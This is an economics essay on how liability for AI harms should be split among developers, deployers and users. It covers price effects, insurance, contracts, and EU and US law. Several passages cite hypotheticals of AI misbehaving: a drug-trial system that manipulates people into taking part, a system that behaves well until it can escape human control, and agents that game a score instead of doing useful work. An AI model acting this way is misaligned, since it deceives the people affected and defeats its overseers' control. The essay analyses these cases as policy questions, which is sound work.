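Suppose hobbyists buy 90 units of a voice-cloning tool and harm nobody, while fraudsters buy 10 units and cause 100 in harm with each. The average harm is 10 per unit. If the price rises by 1, hobbyists buy 19 fewer units and fraudsters buy one fewer. Of the 20 units lost, only one would have been used to cause harm, so the marginal harm is 100/20 = 5. Residual liability adds 10 to the price when 5 would be right, so it drives away too many hobbyists. If hobbyists had bought only three fewer units, the marginal harm would be 100/4 = 25, and adding 10 would be too little.

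Which case fits AI probably depends on the crime. A higher subscription price will hardly deter a thief who hopes to steal thousands of dollars, but it may well make a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message give up.

Hay and Spier give an extreme example of the first case. A product costs $10 to make. Safe users, 99% of the population, value it at $12.99. The other 1% value it at $310.01 and do $300 of harm each. Everybody should have the product, although each harmful user adds only one cent of value after costs and harm. Under user-only liability, the price is $10 and everybody buys. Under residual liability, the average harm of $3 would push the price to $13, one cent more than safe users will pay. Safe users would then stop buying, the price would rise to $310, and only the harmful users would still buy.

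This is a serious objection to charging AI developers for misuse, because a few users seem to cause most of the harm from AI. Hay and Spier show that, for a given average harm, greater differences between users strengthen the case for holding only users liable, provided the more harmful users are less sensitive to price. A court could reduce the damages a developer pays to the marginal harm, but it would need to know how each group of users responds to prices. Lower damages would also weaken the developer's incentive to design a safer product.

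The objection is weaker for AI than for guns for two reasons. First, a gun maker can't see how a gun is used after selling it, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor use and close accounts, so it can partly tell harmful users from safe ones. Second, the objection holds the product's safety fixed. If liability leads a developer to spend $5 on monitoring that prevents $30 of fraud, that gain may far outweigh the loss of hobbyist users.

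### Users who differ in wealth

Residual liability can also make some products too safe. Suppose some users can pay any damages and others can pay nothing, and sellers cannot tell them apart. In the monitoring example, the best choice was to spend $5 on monitoring, which left $20 of harm. Suppose there is also a version with $25 of monitoring, which cuts the harm to $9. All other costs are the same for everyone, so they don't affect the comparison.

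If sellers could tell users apart, they would sell everyone the $5 version. Solvent users would pay $5 for it and expect to pay $20 in damages later. Insolvent users would pay $25, because the seller would owe the damages instead. But when sellers can't tell them apart, insolvent users would pretend to be solvent and pay $5, so no seller can afford to offer that price.

A solvent user who buys the $5 version at $25 pays for liability twice, once in the price and again when someone sues her, for a total of $45. She does better buying the $25 version at cost, for a total of $34 including expected damages. Insolvent users have no reason to switch to that version, since it also costs $25 and extra safety is worth nothing to them. So solvent users buy a product that is safer than it should be, and each wastes $9 compared with the ideal total of $25.

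Under user-only liability, by contrast, solvent users buy the right version, but insolvent users buy the unmonitored one, which does $50 of harm and so wastes $25 per user. If we ignore changes in how much people use the product, user-only liability is better in this example when fewer than about a quarter of users are insolvent. Hay and Spier prove that such a cutoff exists in general. They add that when insolvent users are rare, the market may have no stable outcome, because a seller can always disrupt it by offering everyone a single, moderately priced version.

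### Who should pay for a hallucination

In Hay and Spier's model, buyers can see how safe a product is. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) study the case where buyers can't observe safety. A hallucination is a plausible but false output from an AI model. In one of their examples, a doctor uses AI to help decide on a treatment, and the patient is the injured third party.

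Suppose the doctor is considering surgery, which is worth V to her. With probability q, the surgery will harm the patient by H, which is larger than V, and damage the doctor's reputation by d. The AI recommends for or against the surgery. With probability ρ, its recommendation is reliable and correct; otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can check the recommendation at a cost of k, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can spend money to raise ρ above a publicly known baseline, but the doctor cannot see whether it has done so.

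If the doctor is liable, she checks and operates exactly when she should, given the AI's accuracy. But the developer spends nothing on improving the AI, since it owes no damages and the doctor would not pay more for an improvement she cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in improving the AI, but the doctor owes nothing for following the AI's advice. When her reputation is only a minor concern, she stops checking and operates too often. Because a doctor with more reputation to lose knows she will not check, she may refuse to use the AI at all, even where using it with checks would be worthwhile.

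De Chiara and colleagues find that charging the operator (here the doctor) can be better than charging the developer only if it leads her to check the AI's advice when she otherwise would not. In their numerical illustration, V and d are 4, H is 20, q is 0.3, k is 0.2 and m is 0.8. Their formulas imply that a liable doctor checks favourable advice when ρ is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range she does not use the AI, and above it she trusts the advice without checking. If the developer is liable, she never checks. Charging the doctor gives the better total result up to a baseline of about 65%. Once the technology improves beyond that, the developer's investment is worth more than the doctor's checks, so the developer should pay.

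For low-risk activities, which would be worth undertaking even without advice, holding the developer liable is always better in this model than holding the user liable. This is because the doctor makes the same decisions under either rule, but the developer invests in accuracy only if it is liable.

A compromise is to hold the doctor liable unless she checked the advice, and the developer liable if she did. This further weakens the case for simple operator liability, but it can lead doctors to check too much, merely to shift the blame. Courts would also need proof that the doctor checked and, in some cases, of what she found.

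When accuracy is visible, De Chiara and colleagues get the same answer as Hay and Spier, and operator liability is best in every respect. The best rule therefore depends largely on what customers can learn about a model. They can learn something about accuracy from published benchmarks, but less about how often a model will harm an outsider in a particular hospital or bank. De Chiara and colleagues also assume a single developer and a single user who either buys the product or doesn't, so their analysis cannot show how the split of liability affects the amount of use. They also assume that nobody runs out of money.

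### Users who overestimate their own attention

Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, study users who can see how good a system is but misjudge themselves. Their standard case is a partly self-driving car that sometimes hands control back to the driver. The more the car does by itself, the less attention the driver pays, and the more harm she does when she has to step in. Their worked example has these numbers per user:

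| Autonomy | Chance of stepping in | Cost of stepping in | Harm when stepping in | Development cost | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 0.2 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 39 |

The high-autonomy system is best for society. A quarter of users are "naive", meaning they do not realise that their attention slips, so they expect to cause no harm. They will pay only for the effort the system saves them, which is 16 for low autonomy and 32 for high.

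If users bear all the harm, the developer makes more by selling the low-autonomy system to everyone. If the developer bears the harm and still sells to everyone, it loses 1 on the low-autonomy system (16 − 12 − 5) and earns 1 on the high-autonomy one (32 − 6 − 25), so it chooses the better system. But it can earn 2 by selling the high-autonomy system only to the other three quarters of users, who know their limits and will pay 42 for it because it relieves them of damages as well as effort.

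An even worse outcome, which Obidzinski and Oytana do not mention, is possible with their numbers. At a price of 26, the developer can sell the low-autonomy system to the same three quarters of users and earn 5.5. The total social cost is then 44.5, compared with 41 if users had borne the harm. Making the developer pay for the harm leaves the design unchanged and prices out the users who most need help. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a monopolist can respond to liability by changing whom it sells to.

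In the general model, making the developer bear a larger share of the harm improves the system if everyone buys it, but may reduce sales or prevent the product from being released. If all users know their limits and can be more attentive at some cost, users should instead bear the whole harm. The developer then has a reason to provide a safer design because users will pay for it, and users have a reason to stay alert because they are liable.

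This fits with De Chiara and colleagues' finding that when users can see the risks in both the product and themselves, the price they are willing to pay gives the developer the right incentives. Otherwise, the developer has to bear at least some liability directly.

### What developers' contracts say

Developers and their business customers already divide much of the liability by contract. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in fees over the previous 12 months, and neither owes anything for indirect losses such as lost profits. The limit applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. Anthropic provides the service "as is", and the customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a human should review it first.

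A small deployer with ten subscribers pays the developer $40 a month in access fees for each subscriber, or $4,800 a year. If a fault in the model costs the deployer $40,000 and the developer's liability is capped at one year's fees, the deployer can recover at most $4,800.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar "as is" clause and a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas (2026), a tracking site, lists a version that took effect in January 2026. Its automated summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, gives the same 12-month limit.

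The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages. The developers' main promise concerns intellectual property. Anthropic covers customers when a third party sues them over copyright or similar rights in the model's outputs or training data. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover such claims about outputs, unless the customer switched off safety features or should have known that the output was infringing. Google Cloud announced in 2023 that it would cover claims about both outputs and training data, and its list of covered services includes Google's Gemini models. These promises would not help a deployer whose product someone used for fraud.

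De Chiara and colleagues suggest a reason for a developer to make such promises voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft offered to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. Customers cannot check how carefully a company avoids infringement, but they can see that it will pay if it fails. The promise therefore gives them a reason to believe the company is careful, which makes the product easier to sell. This argument works for copyright because the customer would otherwise face the claim. Customers have much less reason to demand a promise that protects strangers if nobody expects those strangers to sue them.

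Customers also make promises to developers. Anthropic requires its customers to cover third-party claims arising from their inputs or from uses that break its usage policy. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement is broader and includes claims related to any application the customer builds. OpenAI's current service terms also make users responsible for overseeing its agents and for what the agents do on their behalf.

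The developer's terms do not bind people who never accepted them, so the 12-month cap does not limit the claim of someone who loses $40,000 to a fraudster using a coding assistant. She may still lose in court for other reasons. If she wins against the developer, the contract determines only whether the developer can recover the money from its customer.

In that situation, the contract produces something close to residual liability. Suppose the court orders the developer to pay the victim $40,000, and the deployer has promised to cover such claims but has only $2,000. The deployer pays $2,000 and the developer pays the other $38,000. Hay and Spier recommend this order of payment, although the deployer, unlike the buyer they consider, may have had little control over the risk.

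Dean Ball proposes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that AI systems negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use, with terms that depend on the risk. A developer might cover a florist's losses much more generously than a hospital's. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, and in return developers would receive a shield against tort claims. Ball argues that contracts would pay customers more predictably than lawsuits, in which only a few plaintiffs win large sums. He does not think the system would suit catastrophic risks.

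A reader objected in a comment that the harder question concerns an injured stranger who has no contract with anyone. The arithmetic supports this objection, because the developer and customer together gain from every dollar of harm they leave unpaid. If they write the contract and the stranger cannot sue, they have no financial reason to compensate her. Ball would let lawmakers set minimum terms, but bystanders would depend on those terms for nearly all their protection. Someone would still have to decide how much bystanders should receive, which the contracts were supposed to settle.

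### A model bill with joint liability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, takes the opposite approach in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a 2026 model bill for American states. The bill treats the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. One of its stated reasons is that developers use contracts to shift liability onto deployers who can do little to test the model or prevent harm.

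If a model is defective and causes harm, the bill makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, as long as their conduct was a sufficiently direct cause. Under this kind of liability, a victim can normally collect the full damages from any one defendant, and the defendants then divide the amount among themselves. The bill's definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses a model, so in principle users can be liable too.

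Suppose a court finds a coding model defective and holds the developer 70% responsible for a $40,000 fraud and the deployer 30%. The deployer again has only $2,000. If each defendant owed only its own share, the victim would receive $28,000 from the developer and $2,000 from the deployer, leaving $10,000 unpaid. Under joint liability, she can collect the full $40,000 because the developer must also cover the $10,000 the deployer can't pay.

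Victims also gain because they can be paid without first working out which company made the decisive mistake. A developer can avoid liability by proving that someone else changed the model in an unforeseeable way and that this change caused the harm, but ordinary fine-tuning does not count as such a change. The victim must still show that the model was defective. If a fraudster misuses a model that a court considers reasonably safe, the victim gets no compensation under the bill, though she can still bring other claims, such as negligence.

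Joint liability can make the wrong party pay. If a start-up's defective model injures a hospital's patients and the start-up goes bankrupt, the hospital may owe the entire sum, even if it was only slightly at fault, and be unable to recover the start-up's share. Hospitals and banks might therefore avoid useful models, while deployers with no assets to lose would keep using them. Similarly, in the voice-cloning case, a higher price drives away the harmless users first.

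Joint liability also raises legal costs, since a second dispute over shares may follow the victim's own lawsuit. Hay and Spier note that extending liability to manufacturers is practical only if users would leave enough of the damages unpaid to justify the extra expense. They also ask where the chain of responsibility should end. The bomber who attacked a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 used fertiliser, diesel fuel from a service station and a rented truck. It is not obvious that the suppliers of all three should be liable for the 168 deaths. The model bill excludes contributors who are too remote from the harm, but leaves courts to decide who they are.

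The bill also cancels any promise by a deployer to cover the developer's liability, and any contract term that limits claims under the act. This protects small deployers from taking on risks they cannot judge or control. But it prevents a large bank from accepting responsibility, in exchange for a lower fee, for a risk that it controls better than the developer does. As a partial substitute, a developer that has paid a victim can ask a court to make the bank contribute according to its role in causing the harm. How well this replaces a contract depends on how accurately courts can judge each side's role after the event. A narrower rule would cancel these promises only where the deployer could not have tested the model or prevented the harm.

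## Why much of the harm is never paid for

How the law divides liability matters only for harm that somebody pays for, and developers and their customers don't pay for much of the harm. The unpaid share, r, has four main causes. Victims may not find out which product contributed to their loss. The law may not compensate that kind of loss. Victims may be unable to prove their case. Or they may win in court against a company that cannot pay.

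### From harm to payment

Suppose 100 people each lose $40,000 to fraudsters who used the programming assistant. Twenty of them discover that the fraudster used it. The law covers the losses of ten of those 20, and five of those ten can prove that the developer is responsible. The developer then pays for 5% of the harm, even if it can afford every judgment.

These percentages are invented, but they show how quickly the obstacles add up. In the monitoring example, spending the $5 is worthwhile only if the developer expects to pay for at least a sixth of the harm. This developer expects to pay for less than that, so it doesn't monitor.

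Small losses are especially likely to go uncompensated. If a faulty model costs a million people $5 each, the total harm is $5 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $5. Class action lawsuits can help, provided somebody notices the pattern.

If too few successful claims were the only problem, courts could multiply the damages. With one victim in 20 succeeding, damages of $800,000 for each $40,000 loss would make the developer's expected payment equal to the harm. This stops working when the developer cannot afford the larger sum. Both limits appear in the formula for what a company expects to pay:

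**expected payment = (chance of a successful claim) × E[min(damage, assets)]**

Here min(damage, assets) is the smaller of the harm done and what the company can pay, and E is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. The paid share, s, is the expected payment divided by the expected harm. For simplicity, the formula treats claims for small and large harms as equally likely to succeed.

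Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets releases a model that could cause either a serious accident or a catastrophe, and every claim succeeds:

| | Chance | Harm | Expected harm | Most it can pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 million | $50 billion | $5 million |
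| **Total** | | | **$110 million** | | **$15 million** |

If every claim can be proved, the developer expects to pay $15 million of the $110 million, or about 14%. If only half of the claims succeed, it expects to pay 7%. Even $50 billion may be more than the developer could pay, because much of an AI company's value lies in its future sales, which a catastrophe could wipe out before a court reached a judgment.

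The low average also distorts the developer's choice of precautions. Halving the chance of the accident saves both society and the developer $5 million. Halving the chance of the catastrophe saves society $50 million but the developer only $2.5 million. The developer gains nothing from halving the size of the catastrophe to $500 billion, because it would be bankrupt either way. A developer that cares only about profit would therefore spend $4 million to halve the chance of the accident, but not $3 million to halve the chance of the catastrophe.

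### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full damages they could owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 judgment can lose only $30,000, so the threat affects them no more than a $30,000 judgment would.

In the notation used earlier, the socially best level of care x minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, an injurer that has assets y below L and considers only average gains and losses minimises x + p(x)y, so it takes too little care. It also engages in too much activity, because it goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds x + p(x)y, even if the benefit is less than x + p(x)L. Shavell's example is an electric company with $100 million of assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

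The problem is less severe under negligence. Suppose the developer in the monitoring example has only $5,000, so a single fraud would bankrupt it. Without monitoring, one month of use in 800 leads to a fraud, so the company expects to lose $6.25 per month of use. Under strict liability, monitoring would cost it $5 and still leave $2.50 in expected damages, a total of $7.50, so it does not monitor. Under negligence, it does monitor, because spending the $5 frees it from all damages. With these numbers, a company takes the right care under negligence if it has more than $4,000, but under strict liability it needs about $6,700.

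So the earlier case for strict liability is weaker when the injurer is poor. But a negligence rule does not always lead a poor developer to take worthwhile precautions either. In the catastrophe example, escaping all liability is worth $5 million to the developer, so it would still not spend $10 million on a precaution worth $50 million to society.

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Shavell shows that injurers who don't mind risk never buy cover in this situation, and those who dislike risk buy it only if their assets are large enough.

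Governments can make insurance compulsory. The premium then reflects the whole expected harm, which discourages activities that are not worth their risk. If the insurer can observe precautions, it will charge careful companies less, and they will take the right amount of care. If it cannot, it must charge every company the same, and a fully insured company then has no financial reason to be careful. In another of Shavell's examples, a utility worth $200 million must carry a $1 billion policy. It may cut back on safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk.

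An insurer could probably check whether an AI developer runs a misuse filter, but would find it much harder to judge whether researchers looked hard enough for dangerous behaviour before release.

A government could also require a minimum level of assets, but this shuts out companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. Shavell imagines a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 and possible losses of several million. A company willing to pay $100,000 for the right to operate should be allowed to, but a $2 million asset requirement might exclude it. A requirement large enough to cover a trillion-dollar loss would exclude nearly every company. Shavell returned to both remedies two decades later, with similar reservations, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005).

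### Evidence from oil wells and toxic waste

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a 2001 Texas law that made oil and gas producers cover more of the harm they might cause by requiring them to buy private insurance for environmental damage. Before the law, a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the state with its "orphan" wells, which pollute groundwater if nobody seals them. Insurers set premiums according to each producer's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019).

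The state's oil regulator had assigned each producer a month to renew its annual licence, and the rule applied to each producer from its first renewal after the start of March 2002. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already needed cover with similar ones that did not yet. He also compared small producers with large ones, which already had enough assets at stake to worry about damages.

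The rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. The smaller producers that stayed cut their output by about 5%. Among producers that left the industry, the number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65%. Violations of water protection rules per lease fell by 25%.

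Well blowouts fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. These estimates are less certain than the others because he had only statewide totals and could not tell which producers were responsible. The overall pattern still matches Shavell's theory. Some producers had been in business only because they did not expect to pay for their damage, and larger producers with better records took over most of their output.

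The requirement did not end the problem, because compulsory cover works only to the extent that the amount of cover matches the harm. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts Texas's bill for cleaning up orphan wells at a record $202 million. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* found that, across the 15 states that produce nearly all American oil and gas, the money set aside covers less than 2% of a projected $151 billion in cleanup costs.

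Companies can also pass their liability to someone poorer. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), 8% of wells change hands in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed than similar unsold wells. Some of these sales make sense, since a small company can often run an old well more cheaply. But an AI developer could avoid liability in a similar way by leaving its riskiest applications to deployers with few assets, unless joint liability keeps the developer responsible for the harm.

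The opposite kind of change, in which companies gained protection, came in 1998. The US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company generally does not have to pay to clean up its insolvent subsidiary's toxic waste unless the parent itself ran the site. Courts in some parts of the country already followed a similar rule, while others had held parents liable simply for having control over the subsidiary. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) measured the ruling's effect on pollution by comparing plants where it gave parents new protection with plants where it changed little, including plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals.

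Akey and Appel's sample covered 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, while output and employment did not change noticeably. The extra waste therefore came from taking less care rather than from producing more. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts and in parents close to financial trouble, which is where limited liability should matter most.

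Neither study is about software, and both concern harm that regulators can usually trace to a site and its owner. AI fraud is harder to trace, so changing what a company can afford to pay might make less difference there. The comparison seems closer for a large disaster with an obvious source.

### What European law requires

The main new European law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which European Union (EU) member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that it applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December, so developers are still selling under the old rules in early December. By June, only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a government is late, victims generally cannot enforce the directive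 against a private company until the national law passes.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not at fault. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the directive now covers AI and other software, and victims can claim for psychological harm. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new rights for victims to see a company's evidence. It adds that courts may in some cases presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, unless the company shows otherwise.

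These changes reduce the second and third causes of unpaid harm, with a large exception for lost money. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. A fraud victim who loses $40,000 would therefore get nothing under the directive, even if she could show that the coding model was defective, and would need to rely on another part of national law. De Boiscuillé (2026), in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, concludes that the directive is broader than the old law but still limited in compensating victims.

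A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new law. Parliament's centrist parties were divided over reviving the rules in October 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

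### What American law requires

In the United States, most liability for AI comes from general tort law, which courts develop case by case and which varies by state. Victims mainly sue for negligence. A careful developer is not liable for negligence, so it does not pay for the $20 of harm that remains after monitoring, even if courts make no mistakes.

Courts may also set the standard of care too low. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects them to ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. In the same way, they ask whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. If someone bypasses a model's safeguards and uses it for a huge internet scam, Weil thinks the developer is unlikely to be liable as long as it took the standard precautions, even if its engineers knew those precautions would probably fail.

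Weil wants courts to treat developing the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to keep negligence as the main rule, partly because it accounts better for benefits to outsiders. But he wants courts to extend it in two ways. First, if a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, developers should owe compensation for some financial and emotional losses that the law does not now cover. Second, if a model does something like committing a crime, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would help victims who cannot find out what happened inside the company.

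Product liability is a possible alternative, but the Future of Life Institute points out that courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early case, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

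Even if a model counts as a product, victims must show that it was defective. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) proposes asking whether a safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Properly warned consumers don't expect a product to be free of all risk, so a developer would not be liable merely because its AI caused harm. This avoids punishing developers for adding safeguards that sometimes fail. But the test fits less well when the victim never used the product, because a warning in the terms of service does not help that person.

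Most of the early lawsuits involve harm to the user. Besides *Garcia*, Ramakrishnan cites *Montoya*, against the same company, and *Raine* and *Shamblin*, both against OpenAI. Lawsuits over harm to someone else are a better test of whether developers pay for externalities. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the son's delusions about her. The plaintiff in such a case must show both that the chatbot was defective or its maker careless, and that the maker is legally responsible for a killing another person chose to commit.

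Ramakrishnan raises another problem that better rules for victims would not solve. Society depends on developers to find out what their models can do, but a developer that looks for dangers and records them creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of harm, saving the developer $1.5 million in damages. If the test's records also raise the developer's expected damages for other harms by $1 million, the developer is better off not testing. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers are investigating the risks properly.

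### When insurers exclude AI

Insurance can increase the amount a company is able to pay, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

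Suppose a restaurant with $200,000 of assets uses a language model to write its allergy labels. A wrong label injures a diner, and her damages are $800,000. If the restaurant has an ordinary $1 million liability policy, she receives the whole sum. If the policy excludes harm caused by AI, she receives at most $200,000 from the restaurant and must try to recover the rest from the developer.

By Shavell's reasoning, the effect on care could go either way. Without insurance, the restaurant risks its own $200,000, so it has more reason to check the labels. But it also loses an insurer that might have required checks, and it no longer pays a premium that reflects the full risk of using the model.

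*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests legislation requiring liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI. Such a law would have little effect if insurers refused to sell the insurance. They might refuse because they have few past losses to calculate premiums from, or because a single fault in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

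*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes it easier for victims of nuclear accidents to claim compensation but caps what plant operators owe. Weil objects in his Noema article that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than to reduce the risk. Safety rules can reduce the risk from reactors instead, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to write such rules for advanced AI.

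A cap leaves any harm above it unpaid. If the harm exceeds the developer's assets, though, removing the cap raises the payment only to the value of those assets, which is 5% of the harm in the trillion-dollar example.

### Charging more for smaller harms

If a company cannot pay for a catastrophe, courts could make it pay more for the smaller harms it can afford. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) analyses this idea for products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents but may also carry an extreme risk for which the developer can't be held fully liable. The developer therefore gives the product too much autonomy. Setting damages for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can correct this and raise welfare, even if it discourages some research.

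Suppose each extra level of autonomy adds $2 of expected harm from ordinary accidents and $3 from extreme ones, and the developer pays nothing for the extreme ones. If courts set damages for ordinary accidents at two and a half times the harm, the developer expects to pay $5 for each extra level, which is the full expected harm. It then chooses the level of autonomy that is best for society.

The effect on research depends on which risks the research reduces. If a discovery halves both kinds of harm, it saves society and the developer $2.50 each per level, so the developer's incentive to look for it matches the benefit to society. If it halves only the extreme risk, society saves $1.50 and the developer saves nothing. If it halves only the ordinary risk, society saves $1 but the developer saves $2.50, so the developer will spend too much on it.

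Chen and Hua reach the same conclusion in general terms in the version published in the *Economic Journal* in 2026. A well-designed liability rule can lead to both the right autonomy and the right research if the research reduces all kinds of risk, but no liability rule can do so if the research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk. In that case, regulation that limits the extreme risk directly can work better. This is a serious limit on liability for AI, because preventing a model from helping to build a biological weapon may require quite different work from preventing everyday errors.

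Weil's more selective proposal would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, only when an accident looks like a near miss for something much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, and punitive damages would charge the company for the risk that a system that deceives people could have done far greater harm.

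In the earlier example, the developer expected to pay only $5 million of the $100 million in expected harm from the catastrophe, so punitive damages would have to cover the other $95 million. Suppose that the $1 billion accident, which has a 1% chance of happening, is a near miss for the catastrophe. Punitive damages of $9.5 billion for each such accident would add $95 million to the developer's expected payments, bringing them to $110 million, the full expected harm from both events. The developer could pay these damages because it has $50 billion of assets.

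This works because the near miss is 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. If it were only ten times as likely, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, more than the developer owns. Weil argues that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with only ten, they probably cannot deal with the most extreme risks. In a comment on his proposal, he accepts that liability will not be enough to prevent disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by near misses. One example would be a system that behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control.

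Another difficulty is that developers might prevent the near misses without making catastrophes less likely. Weil concedes this and would make punitive damages higher the more the precautions that prevent the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. Damages would be high if the developer could have prevented the manipulation in the drug trial only by making the system more honest in general, and low if a narrow rule about recruiting volunteers would have worked just as well. This is sensible, but courts would have to judge a technical question on which experts may disagree, as well as estimate the chance and size of a disaster that has never happened.

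Near misses are also evidence that a developer would rather not find, which makes Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure more pressing. American constitutional law is another obstacle to very large awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards will be lawful if they are ten or more times the victim's compensation. An award of $9.5 billion after a $1 billion accident would be 9.5 times the compensation, just below that level. The same award after a near miss that did $1 million of damage would be 9,500 times the compensation.

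Weil himself lists other limits. Nobody could sue over harms with many contributing causes, such as the spread of misinformation. Developers might move to countries with weaker laws. He accepts that, if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to require approval before release.

Both proposals also depend on victims winning cases over ordinary harm. Multiplying damages by two and a half makes little difference if the law does not cover the loss.

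### Reputation and investors

Developers may have reasons other than lawsuits to avoid causing harm. A developer known for dangerous products may lose customers, staff and investors. If these losses are large enough, the unpaid share of the harm may matter less than the arithmetic suggests.

This seems right for harm to users, at least where they can see which products are risky. It is less convincing for harm to strangers, which does not make a product less useful to its customers. Akey and Appel cite a 2005 article in which Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues measured how much companies' shares fell in value after the companies broke environmental laws. The losses were about the same size as the fines and other legal costs, which suggests that customers and business partners added little further punishment.

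Investors care about harm to outsiders mainly when they expect the company to pay for it, so pressure from investors tends not to replace liability. Around the court hearing in the *Bestfoods* case, shares of the parent companies most exposed to the case rose by about 1%. Shareholders valued protection from cleanup costs, even though the protection led to more pollution.

Losses from a damaged reputation have the same upper limit as legal damages, because a company's owners can lose no more than they have invested. If the $50 billion in the catastrophe example includes the full value of the developer's reputation, then lawsuits and a ruined reputation together can cost it at most $50 billion. Some of the public's anger after an AI disaster would probably also fall on rival developers, so the company responsible would not bear all of the reputational harm.

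Pinter's November 2026 paper on the limits of market discipline studies how prices restrain AI agents, not how reputation restrains companies. In his model, an agent cares partly about its firm's profit and partly about a score that it can raise without doing useful work. When agents use more computing capacity to raise the score, firms have less useful AI work and need fewer employees, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable, so the agents shift partly back to it.

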